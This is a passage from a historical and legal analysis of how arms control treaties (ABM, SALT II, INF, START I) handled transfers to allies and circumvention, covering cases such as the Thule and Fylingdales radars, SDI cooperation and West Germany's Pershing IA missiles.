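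The negotiating record contradicts the administration's reading. The American negotiator Raymond Garthoff suggested the words "currently consisting of" in December 1971, after reminding his Soviet counterparts that there could be future systems. They accepted the wording the next day and called this a concession that some of their delegation had strongly opposed. All but one of the American negotiators rejected the new reading. The administration continued to call it "fully justified" but agreed to follow the old one for the time being.

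### The radars at Thule and Fylingdales

When the treaty was signed, the United States already had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and at Fylingdales in northern England. It had not built them for an ABM role or tested them in one, so they were not ABM radars, and Article IX did not apply to them even though they were abroad.

Article VI required any early-warning radar that a party deployed "in the future" to be on the periphery of its national territory and face outward. Both countries needed warning of an attack, so a complete ban was not an option. But an outward-facing radar at the border is badly placed to guide interceptors over the country behind it, and it is vulnerable to attack. No site in Greenland or England is on the periphery of US territory, so Article VI in effect banned new early-warning radars abroad while allowing existing ones to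 remain.

In July 1983 the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule. A phased array steers its beam electronically and can track many objects at once, which makes it far more useful for missile defence than the older type. Agreed Statement F therefore banned large phased arrays, with exceptions that included the early-warning radars allowed by Article VI. The Thule radar began operating in 1987, and a similar one for Fylingdales followed.

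The Soviet Union first complained privately in autumn 1983, around the time the United States accused it of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. In 1985 it made the complaint public and offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped at Thule and gave up the Fylingdales plan. On 24 July 1987 the Soviet foreign ministry protested that the treaty did not allow such a "qualitatively new" tracking system outside US territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos*. Fischer's *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland* (1993) notes that Thule had also become a major issue in Danish security policy by then.

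A Soviet internal memorandum of November 1987, published in the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, bases the complaint about the new radars on Article VI. It also says that they resembled ABM radars, but does not accuse the United States of breaching Article IX. If Moscow could have shown that they were ABM radars, Article IX would have banned them from foreign soil, even as replacements for older radars.

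The United States replied that it was only modernising two existing stations. The treaty text gives this argument limited support, because Article VII permits modernisation only of "ABM systems or their components", and the US position depended on these radars being neither. A secret understanding reportedly allowed a party to replace an old ABM radar with a new one on the same site, and US officials argued that the same should apply to early-warning radars.

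The Soviet reading is the more natural one, and some Americans agreed with it. In 1980 the Air Force had told Congress that it was not planning phased arrays at these sites, partly because they might conflict with the treaty. John Rhinelander, who had been legal adviser to the US negotiators, later rated the radars on a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 100 (the clearest violation), putting Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation, defended both. The radars had little military importance, because they were too far from American cities to help much in defending them.

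Moscow did not get the trade it wanted, Krasnoyarsk for Thule and Fylingdales. The US delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty had instructions to reject any such exchange, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. In September 1989 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle Krasnoyarsk without conditions, and it later admitted that the radar was a violation. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit its two radars, which stayed in place.

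### Allied work on the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. From 1985 the United States invited its allies to take part, and that October it reached an accord with Britain covering 18 areas of research. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain, U.S. Reach ‘Star Wars’ Accord* reported that Britain had asked for about $1.5 billion of work but received no guarantee. Italy signed up in September 1986. By April 1988 West Germany, Israel and Japan had also joined, and allied countries had won over $125 million in contracts (Loebs 1988, *Growing Allied Role in SDI Research*). This was a small share of a programme that had cost about $20 billion by 1990.

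US officials reconciled this with Article IX by keeping the shared work below the level of a component. They already used the same distinction to decide which SDI experiments they could run. On their reading, a subcomponent or an adjunct was not a component, because it could not do the job of an interceptor, launcher or radar. An allied laboratory could therefore work on a sensor, a mirror or a computer program, as long as the United States did not give it a complete interceptor or the blueprints for one. The contracts also mostly brought technology into the United States, which Article IX did not restrict.

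The line was defensible but hard to check from outside. One planned SDI satellite would have tracked Soviet missiles from space, and the programme's managers said it was not a component, mainly because its computers and communications were too weak. A Soviet observer could not have seen how good the computers were. Allied work raised the same difficulty. A government could divide an interceptor into a dozen research contracts and truthfully describe each one as a subcomponent, and the treaty had no rule covering the contracts taken together.

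The legal form of the arrangements mattered for Article X. The Congressional Research Service (1987) quotes a statement that the US government saw its Joint Agreement in Principle with West Germany "rather as a political declaration of intent than as a legally valid document". Such a declaration creates no international obligation, so it can't conflict with the treaty under Article X. Legal form made no difference under Article IX, which applied to any actual transfer.

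The clause did restrict SDI. While the Soviet Union still existed, the Heritage Foundation complained in *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* that Britain, Germany and Israel had all worked on SDI, yet the treaty barred the United States from passing them ABM components and technologies. It called for an agreement to ease the ban. "Technologies" overstates what Agreed Statement G covers, but the complaint suggests that supporters of missile defence did not think they could work around the ban.

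### Arrow

Arrow is an Israeli interceptor that the United States helped to fund through SDI. Israel was not a party to the ABM Treaty, so the treaty did not restrict what Israel could build. The question was whether the treaty allowed the United States to help.

Its main justification was Arrow's purpose. The original design was reportedly meant to stop missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres. The treaty covered only defences against strategic missiles, and several US agencies set the minimum range of a strategic missile at 1,400 kilometres. That was the range of the shortest-range Soviet submarine missile counted in the 1972 offensive arms agreement. By that measure Arrow was a theatre defence. But the Soviet Union had never agreed to the figure, and it worried that the new generation of theatre defences might work against its strategic missiles.

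Even a more capable Arrow would have been difficult to challenge under Article IX. Israeli engineers designed the interceptor, and the United States mainly contributed money. Paying for another state's interceptor does not transfer one, and Agreed Statement G covers only blueprints that a party provides to others. If Arrow had counted as an ABM system, the American money would have breached a clause worded like the NPT's, which forbids assistance "in any way". Under Article IX, the Soviet Union would have needed evidence that American components or ABM blueprints had gone to Israel.

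### Theatre defences and the 1997 agreements

The treaty deliberately left theatre defences legal. The United States insisted on this in the original negotiations because it wanted the option of defending Europe against shorter-range Soviet missiles. As a safeguard, Article VI bars the parties from giving non-ABM systems the ability to counter strategic missiles and from testing them "in an ABM mode".

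By the 1990s this safeguard had become a problem for the United States. Some theatre missiles had ranges well over 1,400 kilometres, and a system that could stop them might also have some ability to stop strategic missiles. If the US Army's new interceptor, THAAD, had counted as an ABM system, Article IX would have prevented the United States from selling it to an ally or stationing it abroad. THAAD would also have been illegal at home, because Article V banned mobile ABM systems.

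The two sides started talks on a dividing line in late 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes their positions and the outcome:

| Issue | First US position | Russian position | Agreements of September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of target missile in tests | Up to 5 km per second | Up to 3 km per second | Up to 5 km per second |
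| Range of target missile in tests | No limit | Up to 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km |
| Speed of the interceptor | No limit | Up to 3 km per second | No limit, but different rules above 3 km per second |
| Number and location of systems | No limit | Tied to the size of the threat | General principles only |

Slower systems on land, at sea or in the air automatically complied with Article VI if their owner kept to the target limits. For faster ones, each party still had to judge its own compliance. The US State Department called this a "national responsibility" in a fact sheet included in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997). Some Russian observers thought that both sides had to agree before the United States could deploy a fast system, but the Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto.

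None of these texts mentions the sale of theatre defences to allies. A system's classification therefore determined whether a party could transfer it. Once THAAD counted as a theatre defence, it was not an ABM component, and the treaty allowed the United States to sell it to anyone. The full documents are in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*.

Russia did obtain some wording against circumvention. The preamble to the agreement on faster systems states that theatre defences "must not lead to violation or circumvention of the Treaty", and that the parties will not deploy them for use against each other. Under a separate agreement on confidence-building, each party gives assurances about the numbers and locations of its own systems. But these commitments cover only what the parties themselves deploy. If the United States had sold 20 THAAD batteries to countries near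 Russia, the batteries would have belonged to the buyers, which had made no such commitments to Russia.

Another part of the 1997 package dealt directly with Article IX. The breakup of the Soviet Union left its ABM test range in Kazakhstan and several of its early-warning radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. If Russia had become the only successor, Article IX would have barred it from transferring ABM equipment at the range to Kazakhstan, and a new radar it was building in Belarus would have violated Article VI. A memorandum on succession made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint parties. It treated their combined land as one national territory and exempted transfers among them from Article IX and Agreed Statement G. It also let them keep using existing facilities in countries outside the treaty, such as Latvia, with the host's consent.

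The 1997 agreements never entered into force because the United States did not ratify them. By February 2001, Russia was willing to share theatre defences widely. That month it gave NATO a proposal for mobile units with multinational crews that would protect any European country, whether or not it belonged to an alliance.

### Who decided what the clause covered

The parties took questions of compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, which could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). It worked best when the two sides wanted a common definition. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence noticed that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system, was operating during ABM tests. The United States raised this in the commission and the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the parties agreed on a definition of "tested in an ABM mode". Under it, an air-defence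 radar that only tracked a missile did not count as tested in this way unless an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time.

That definition also affected transfers, because any radar "of a type tested in an ABM mode" counted as an ABM radar under Article II. The Soviet Union later sold the SA-5 to Libya. The sale would arguably have breached Article IX if the earlier tests had counted, but under the 1978 definition it was an ordinary arms export.

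Where the parties had no common definition, each government judged its own programmes. In the United States, the Pentagon was mainly responsible for checking that its own projects complied, and it kept some of its interpretations secret. This arrangement favoured a government that wanted to build something, but it still imposed some restraint. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group warned that planned tests could violate the treaty, for example by using ship-based radars to track long-range missiles. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, responded that the United States would postpone or change the tests if it could not reach agreement with Russia.

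It is hard to say how much Article IX prevented. In 30 years neither side stationed an ABM interceptor abroad or is known to have given one to an ally, but for most of that time the United States had no working ABM system and so had little to export. Better evidence comes from January 2000, when the Clinton administration was planning a limited national defence and gave Russia a draft protocol to amend the treaty. Among other things, the protocol would have let existing early-warning radars perform ABM functions. Without that change, the radars at Thule and Fylingdales would have become ABM radars on foreign soil, which Article IX banned, if the United States had used them to guide interceptors.

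### Missile defence sites after 2002

Russia did not accept the amendments. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Britain agreed in 2003 to an upgrade of Fylingdales for missile defence, and Denmark agreed in 2004 to one at Thule.

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against long-range missiles from Iran. Article IX would plainly have forbidden this, since the interceptors were a version of those that protect the United States. President Barack Obama cancelled the plan in 2009 and replaced it with a system based on the SM-3, a smaller interceptor meant for shorter-range missiles. SM-3 sites opened in Romania in 2016 and in Poland in 2024.

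These sites are a harder case. The SM-3 is faster than 3 kilometres per second, so under the 1997 rules the United States would have judged for itself whether the missile complied, and would probably have called it a theatre defence. It could not have kept up that claim after November 2020, when a newer version of the SM-3 destroyed a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. All interceptors of that type would have been "of a type tested in an ABM mode", and Article IX would have barred the United States from basing them in Poland. The United States had developed this version jointly with Japan, which would also have raised the question of blueprints.

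Russia objected to the bases in Romania and Poland but could no longer cite Article IX. It argued instead that their launchers could also fire cruise missiles, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 prohibited.

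## SALT II's general ban on circumvention

SALT II, the US-Soviet treaty of 1979, set equal ceilings on long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union wanted it to include a non-transfer clause like the ABM Treaty's, which had named what neither side could give to other states. The United States refused, because Britain's missile submarines carried American missiles and other allies hoped to acquire American cruise missiles. The two governments compromised on Article XII, a general ban on circumvention that does not list any items or acts.

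### Counting allied submarines in 1972

The allies had already been an issue in the Interim Agreement, which the two governments signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty. The agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years. Its protocol allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The agreement had no article on transfers or circumvention, and it did not count British and French missile submarines towards the American limit.

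On 17 May 1972 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a unilateral statement about those submarines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of* (1972) prints it in full. Semenov treated NATO as a single force with up to 50 submarines and 800 launchers. The United States had 41 of the submarines and 656 of the launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. He claimed a Soviet right to "a corresponding increase" in submarines if the allies exceeded the number they had in service or under construction at signature. He also wanted later talks to close American missile submarine bases abroad, such as Holy Loch in Scotland.

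Moscow had told Washington that its view of the bases was a "premise" for future talks. Kissinger (1972), President Nixon's national security adviser, told the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, that the word was unacceptable if it implied that both sides shared the premise. Smith rejected Semenov's statement on 24 May. Smith and Semenov repeated their positions on 26 May, the day of signing.

The Soviet claim therefore never bound the United States. Smith had objected to it twice, so Moscow could not argue that Washington had accepted it by staying silent. NATO governments can make that argument about the American answers of 1967 on nuclear sharing, because Moscow did not object to them.

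Semenov's approach had one practical advantage over a ban on transfers. Satellites could count submarines, so Moscow would not have had to prove that Washington had helped to build them. But the approach would also have let France raise the Soviet ceiling by building a submarine, even though France was not a party and the United States did not control its programme.

### The Soviet drafts of 1975

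In the SALT II talks, which began in November 1972, the Soviet Union tried to restrict what the United States could do with or for its allies. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* includes the draft treaty as it stood on 13 November 1975, with brackets around any wording that only one side supported. Two of the relevant articles were Soviet proposals, and both sides had accepted a third.

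| Subject | Draft of November 1975 | Treaty of June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Soviet proposal: no actions that "could lead to" the provisions being weakened or circumvented, through third states or in any other manner | Article XII: no circumvention, through other states or in any other manner |
| Transfer and assistance | Soviet proposal: no transfer of strategic offensive arms to other states, and no help in developing them, "in particular" with components, technical descriptions or blueprints | No such article |
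| Conflicting obligations | Agreed by both sides: no international obligations that conflict with the agreement | Article XIII: the same |

The changes to the first article narrowed it considerably. Under the words "could lead to", a party might have breached the treaty just by creating a risk of circumvention. The word "weakened" was broader still. A new American missile in West Germany might weaken a ceiling on intercontinental missiles by adding to the threat the ceiling was meant to limit, without obviously evading it. Article XII of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* covers only actual circumvention.

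The second Soviet article in the 1975 draft would have gone further than the ABM Treaty's rule on blueprints, which applied only to documents "specially worked out" for missile defences. The Soviet article had no such test. It banned help with development in general and mentioned components and blueprints only as examples. Under it, the United States could not have sold Britain new submarine missiles or helped British engineers design their own.

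In August 1975 Semenov also asked the United States to promise, in a separate statement, not to build up nuclear systems that could reach Soviet territory because of where it had stationed them, and to take steps to reduce them. These "forward-based systems" were mainly aircraft in Europe and on carriers. The Soviet Union had accepted ceilings that left them out when President Gerald Ford met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at Vladivostok in November 1974. The circumvention article and the statement would together have restricted them anyway. A week after making this request, Semenov announced that Moscow would raise both forward-based systems and other countries' nuclear weapons in the next round of talks. The United States refused to put either on the agenda.

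An American cover note to the draft outlines a smaller agreement, limited to what the two sides had already settled. It would have postponed the circumvention and transfer issues and deleted the two Soviet articles, but kept the article on conflicting obligations. It would also have left cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range unlimited for the time being. These postponements were consistent, because transferring these missiles could hardly circumvent an agreement that did not limit them. The smaller agreement was never concluded, and in 1977 the new Carter administration took up all these questions again.

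### Cruise missiles and the 600-kilometre limit

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. By the mid-1970s American engineers expected to build accurate cruise missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Several European governments saw them as an affordable way to strike targets deep in the East. Manfred Wörner, who chaired the West German parliament's defence committee, wrote in 1977 that NATO had to exploit technologies such as cruise missiles to repel a large Soviet attack.

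SALT II's own ceilings, which were to last until the end of 1985, covered cruise missiles on bombers, while a protocol due to expire on 31 December 1981 covered those on land and at sea. The protocol barred both parties from deploying cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on land-based or sea-based launchers, but allowed them to test such missiles if they did not carry several independently targetable warheads. Agreed statements defined range as the greatest distance a missile could fly before it ran out of fuel, and applied that range to every missile of the same type. A party therefore could not exempt a 2,500-kilometre missile by promising to use it only at short range.

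The United States had accepted these limits as a concession. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records a White House meeting in July 1977 at which the arms control director, Paul Warnke, pointed out that nobody at Vladivostok had discussed limits on land-based and sea-based cruise missiles. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said at the meeting that the Soviets apparently thought they could press Washington for concessions through its European allies.

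The protocol did not bind those allies, so Britain or West Germany could lawfully have built and deployed a 2,500-kilometre cruise missile in 1980. But they would have wanted American missiles, or at least American engines and guidance systems. If Article XII barred the United States from supplying these, the protocol would have limited European forces almost as effectively as if European governments had signed it.

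European officials also thought the bargain was lopsided. SALT II did not restrict the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that could hit any target in Western Europe but could not reach the United States from its bases. According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), these officials did not understand why Washington had accepted the 600-kilometre limit so readily.

### The assurances of December 1977

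In November 1977 Vance told senators that any agreement had to leave the United States and its allies at least as strong relative to the Soviet Union as they would be without it (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). A clause that cut the allies off from American cruise missiles might well have failed this test.

NATO ministers met the following month and wanted to know how the treaty would affect them. On 7 December Defense Secretary Harold Brown told them that the United States had made "no commitment not to transfer technology to its European allies". The next day Vance assured them that the protocol's limits on cruise missiles would end completely when the protocol did. These assurances seem to have satisfied the ministers for the moment. The British foreign secretary, David Owen, said his government had no criticism of how Washington had consulted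 Europe.

The doubts returned in 1978. According to the Heritage Foundation, European leaders knew that temporary limits are hard to end while negotiations continue, and that Moscow could demand an extension as a condition of a SALT III agreement. The West German politician Kurt Birrenbach thought that after three years the Europeans would still have the cruise missile option only "in theory".

Brown's assurance was accurate but covered only commitments the United States had already made. By the time he spoke, Washington had prepared a compromise on circumvention. Brzezinski (1977), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, passed on President Jimmy Carter's instructions after a meeting on 22 November. The US delegation was to hold its existing position for now and not mention the "fallback non-circumvention formula" to the Soviets until the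 United States had held initial talks with Britain, France and West Germany.

In January 1978 officials decided to consult NATO as well, according to an editorial note to Brzezinski's (1978) *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. By 21 April the Soviets had the formula. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, Vance reported from Moscow that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had reaffirmed their agreement on the fallback language. Both men insisted that nothing was final until everything was, but Article XII almost certainly comes from this American formula. The consultations were also part of a wider change in which NATO allies, according to *Beyond Parity*, a history of the period, started to "co-shape" US arms control in the Carter years.

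### Rival readings of Article XII

The agreed wording left the clause's meaning unsettled. Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator who had become a leading critic of the treaty, discussed the clause in a January 1979 paper quoted by the Heritage Foundation. He said it appeared to ban significant transfers of treaty-limited weapons to third countries, but that it was "not clear" how far it also banned transfers of components or technology. The Soviet government reportedly read it as covering components, blueprints and any technology directly relevant to those weapons. The US government denied that the clause had this effect.

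The reported Soviet reading would have restored most of the transfer article that Moscow had failed to get, but the negotiating history counts against it. In 1975 the Soviet Union had proposed separate articles on circumvention and transfer, which suggests that it did not expect the circumvention article to cover transfers. The United States then accepted a version of the circumvention article and refused the transfer article. Moscow could reply that it had given up the transfer article because the words "in any other manner" already covered the worst cases. That argument is less convincing, but the text does not rule it out.

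An agreed statement could have resolved the question. The two governments wrote dozens for SALT II, including detailed rules for telling bomber types apart by their visible features, but none for Article XII. To agree on one, they would probably have had to reopen the whole dispute over transfers.

The United States instead explained its reading to its allies, in a statement to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, in June 1979. It argued that Article XII only made explicit a duty that every party to a treaty already has, and added nothing to the specific limits in the treaty and protocol. Washington had refused a non-transfer clause and had told the Soviets that transfers to allies would continue. It would decide on allied requests case by case, as before. In outline, the statement distinguished between three kinds of weapon:

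- **Weapons the agreement did not limit.** The United States could transfer these, and the technology for them, freely.
- **Weapons the agreement limited in number.** Article XII did not necessarily prevent their transfer. Submarine missiles were in this group.
- **Weapons the agreement prohibited to the United States itself.** Transferring these could be circumvention, and the United States accepted that this would be so even without Article XII.

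The statement also promised that existing cooperation with allies would continue, including help in modernising their forces.

This reading was sensible, but it was hard to apply to weapons that were partly permitted and partly prohibited. For example, Britain might have asked in 1980 for land-based cruise missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres, which the protocol allowed the United States to test but not to deploy. A case-by-case approach let Washington put off deciding whether it could supply such missiles, a question that would no longer have mattered once the protocol expired.

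The claim that Article XII added nothing is also hard to reconcile with the effort both sides put into it. Lawyers usually presume that a treaty article has some effect of its own, but on the American reading, Article XII mainly let the Soviet Union say that it had obtained a clause. The statement was also only an interpretive declaration, so it could reassure West Germany and Britain but did not bind the Soviet Union.

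The administration took the same position with the Senate. In November 1979, the Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 6 to recommend the treaty, with a list of conditions. The full Senate never voted on it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay its debate.

### Soviet charges under an unratified treaty

Both governments nevertheless promised to respect SALT II. Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut the agreement if Moscow showed equal restraint. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a state that signs a treaty must also refrain from defeating its object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The Soviet Union could therefore accuse the United States of circumvention,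 but the charge would mostly be that it had broken a political promise.

The Soviet Union's main complaint was about new American missiles in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, and the first arrived in November 1983. In January 1984, shortly after Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of arms control agreements, the Soviet Union published its own list of American violations, which included the charge that these missiles circumvented SALT II.

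The Soviet Union argued that the United States had obtained extra strategic weapons by using the territory of other states. SALT II limited the weapons each country could use to strike the other's homeland, but the new missiles could hit Soviet territory from West Germany or Britain without counting towards any American ceiling. Article XII expressly mentioned circumvention through other states.

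The United States replied that SALT II did not limit these missiles. The treaty defined an intercontinental missile as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres, and the Pershing II's range was about 1,800. The cruise missiles did exceed the protocol's 600-kilometre range limit, but the protocol would have expired almost two years before they arrived. Both governments had agreed to that expiry date, so it would be odd if Article XII continued the same ban indefinitely. The Soviet Union had also kept its SS-20s outside SALT II, and by 1984 it had deployed several hundred of them.

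The American reply is the better reading of the text. Geography gives the Soviet complaint some force, since an American missile in West Germany threatens Moscow in a way that a Soviet missile in Poland does not threaten Washington. But Soviet negotiators had known this since the talks began. They had asked for limits on forward-based systems and a ban on weakening the treaty, and signed without either. The 1975 wording would have made their case much stronger.

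Moscow also objected to the 1980 agreement by the United States to sell Trident submarine missiles to Britain. SALT II limited this class of weapon, but British submarines did not count toward the treaty's limits, and each Trident could carry more warheads than the Polaris missile it replaced. A Soviet official could reasonably argue that the sale was circumvention through another state.

The United States could point out that it had supplied Britain with submarine missiles since the 1960s and had told the Soviets that such transfers would continue. SALT II also counted launchers, not missiles, and Britain planned to replace four 16-launcher submarines with four new ones carrying the same number, so its launcher total would not rise. Britain would also own the missiles, fit its own warheads and decide whether to fire them. These points make it difficult to describe Trident as a disguised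 American weapon, but they are a weaker answer to the complaint that American help made the British force far more powerful.

The non-undermining clause, Article XIII, did not help Moscow in either dispute. The Trident sale created an international obligation to deliver missiles, but this conflicted with SALT II only if Article XII already prohibited the delivery. NATO's 1979 decision scheduled deployments for after the protocol expired, so it did not conflict with the protocol's ban.

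Neither charge changed what the United States did. Article XVII left such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, which could not rule on them. Britain received its Tridents, and the missiles in Europe stayed until the two countries agreed in 1987 to abolish that class of weapon. Reagan had already ended the US commitment to SALT II in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's ceilings by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

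### The case for and against open wording

SALT II already contained many specific rules against evasion. A party could not store spare intercontinental missiles at launch sites, convert space launchers into missile launchers, or turn transport aircraft into heavy bombers. Article IV forbade converting launchers of shorter-range missiles into launchers of intercontinental ones. This rule mattered particularly to the United States because the shorter-range SS-20 appeared to share components with the intercontinental SS-16. For the same reason, the United States also insisted on a ban on the SS-16.

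All these rules dealt with methods the negotiators had foreseen, and they restricted what a party did with its own forces. None would clearly have stopped the Soviet Union, once it had reached its ceiling, from building 100 intercontinental missile launchers in Cuba and calling them Cuban. The NPT would have barred it from handing over the warheads, but not the missiles. The best argument for a general clause is that Article XII is the only article of SALT II that plainly addresses such a scheme.

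But the Cuban example also shows why the ban would have been hard to apply. The United States would have called the launchers circumvention. The Soviet Union could have quoted the American position that transferring weapons the treaty limited in number to an ally was not necessarily a breach, and asked how Cuba differed from Britain. A good answer is that Britain controlled its own force, while Cuba would have controlled the launchers only in name. But Article XII does not mention control, so each government could have chosen the test that suited it.

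One of SALT II's specific rules allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. In the mid-1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing a second, the SS-25, which Moscow described as a permitted modernisation of an older missile. This dispute also ended without agreement. No measurement could have shown whether Trident was circumvention, but here the two sides were at least arguing about facts that tests could reveal, because the treaty defined a new type partly by a difference of more than five per cent in measurements such as length and launch-weight.

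The vague wording helped the two sides agree, since the United States would not have signed the Soviet transfer article and the Soviet Union wanted some clause on third states. But it gave the Soviet Union little protection. In December 1982, ten years after Semenov's statement, the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce the SS-20s facing Europe to 162, the number of missiles that Britain and France had between them. The Soviet Union was again trying to count the allies' weapons, and the United States again refused.

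## INF, START I and New START: exempting existing cooperation with allies

The treaties after SALT II dropped its general ban on circumvention. START I (1991) and New START (2010) instead had a narrower ban on transferring strategic weapons to other countries, with an exemption for existing cooperation with allies. In practice, the exemption covered only the American supply of submarine missiles to Britain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had neither the transfer ban nor the exemption, and its negotiators had to deal with an ally's missiles more indirectly.

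### The INF Treaty and West Germany's Pershing IAs

Talks on intermediate-range missiles advanced after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting in 1986 that British and French forces count towards the American total. He and Reagan signed a treaty on 8 December 1987 that required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never to build more. The Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reproduces the treaty's text, including Article XIV, in which the parties promise not to assume "any international obligations or undertakings which would conflict with its provisions".

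This is the usual limited non-undermining clause. The treaty has no article on transfer or circumvention. A transfer ban mattered less here than in SALT II, because a party barred from building or owning a missile soon has none to transfer. The party could still have passed on parts or designs, which Article XIV did not plainly forbid.

The INF Treaty applied only to the parties' own missiles. West Germany had 72 American-made Pershing IAs, which it had deployed in the 1960s, with a range of about 740 kilometres. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*, West Germany controlled the launchers and the United States controlled the warheads. The treaty lists the Pershing IA among the types that the United States had to eliminate, but West Germany could lawfully keep its own.

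By July 1987 the Soviet Union was demanding that the treaty cover the American warheads for these missiles. The United States replied that the talks were bilateral and could not deal with other countries' weapons or affect existing patterns of cooperation, a phrase it later got into START I. West Germany also refused. A defence ministry spokesman said the country would keep the missiles as long as it faced superior Soviet conventional forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The governing party's disarmament spokesman complained that Moscow had raised the issue only when an agreement was already likely.

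On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl gave way and announced that West Germany would not modernise the missiles and would eventually dismantle them, provided, among other conditions, that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their own missiles worldwide. The concession gave up little military capability, since the missiles were old and losing their readiness, but Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, stresses their political and symbolic value. The White House supported Kohl the same day but insisted that the missiles "have not been and will not be" a matter for US-Soviet negotiations (Reagan Library (1987)).

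The Soviet spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, welcomed Kohl's statement but still wanted a specific American commitment on the warheads, Time reported. His demand was reasonable, because Kohl's promise placed the United States under no obligation to the Soviet Union, and a later chancellor might have taken a different view.

The negotiators agreed on wording that did not mention West Germany. A protocol to the treaty covered re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. If a unilateral decision released any of these from an existing programme of cooperation, the country that owned them had to bring them home and destroy them in the last 15 days of the three-year elimination period. This gave Moscow an American obligation covering the Pershing IA's re-entry vehicles, but the obligation depended on a German decision, and the text did not cover the German missiles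 themselves. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Kohl's declaration made the agreement possible.

The Soviet Union later benefited from the rule that only the parties' own missiles counted. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet-made SS-23s, a type that the treaty required Moscow to destroy. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. When the treaty was signed, the Los Angeles Times had listed SS-23s only in the western Soviet Union. Moscow said that it had handed the missiles over before the treaty. The text supported this defence about as well as it had supported the American position on the Pershing IAs. But everyone had known about the West German Pershings during the negotiations, and Washington accused Moscow of bad faith.

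### START I's ban on transfers

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and was far more detailed than its predecessors. When the two delegations initialled it on 29 July 1991, the American negotiator, Linton Brooks, noted that the text had grown from 59 pages in the first draft to more than 600 (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, 1991).

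Article XVI of the *START Treaty* (State Department) is a non-undermining clause that also requires the parties to consult about any ambiguity. It does not apply to "patterns of cooperation, including obligations", that a party already had with a third state on strategic arms when the treaty was signed.

The ban on transfers is in the First Agreed Statement, one of 38 in an annex. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, works in this order:

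- Neither party may hand over to a third state any strategic weapon that the treaty limits.
- Neither this ban nor Article XVI applies to patterns of cooperation that existed at signature.
- If a party makes an exempt transfer, it must notify the other. This duty comes from a separate protocol on notifications.

The exemption had to cover both the ban on transfers and Article XVI's ban on conflicting obligations. The United States had contracted to deliver missiles to Britain, and if the exemption had covered only transfers, the Soviet Union could have argued that the contract itself was a conflicting obligation.

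An agreed statement in this annex has the same legal force as an article. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, calls the statements legally binding and an integral part of the treaty. Using an agreed statement improved on SALT II, where the United States explained its reading of Article XII to its allies but did not bind the Soviet Union to it.

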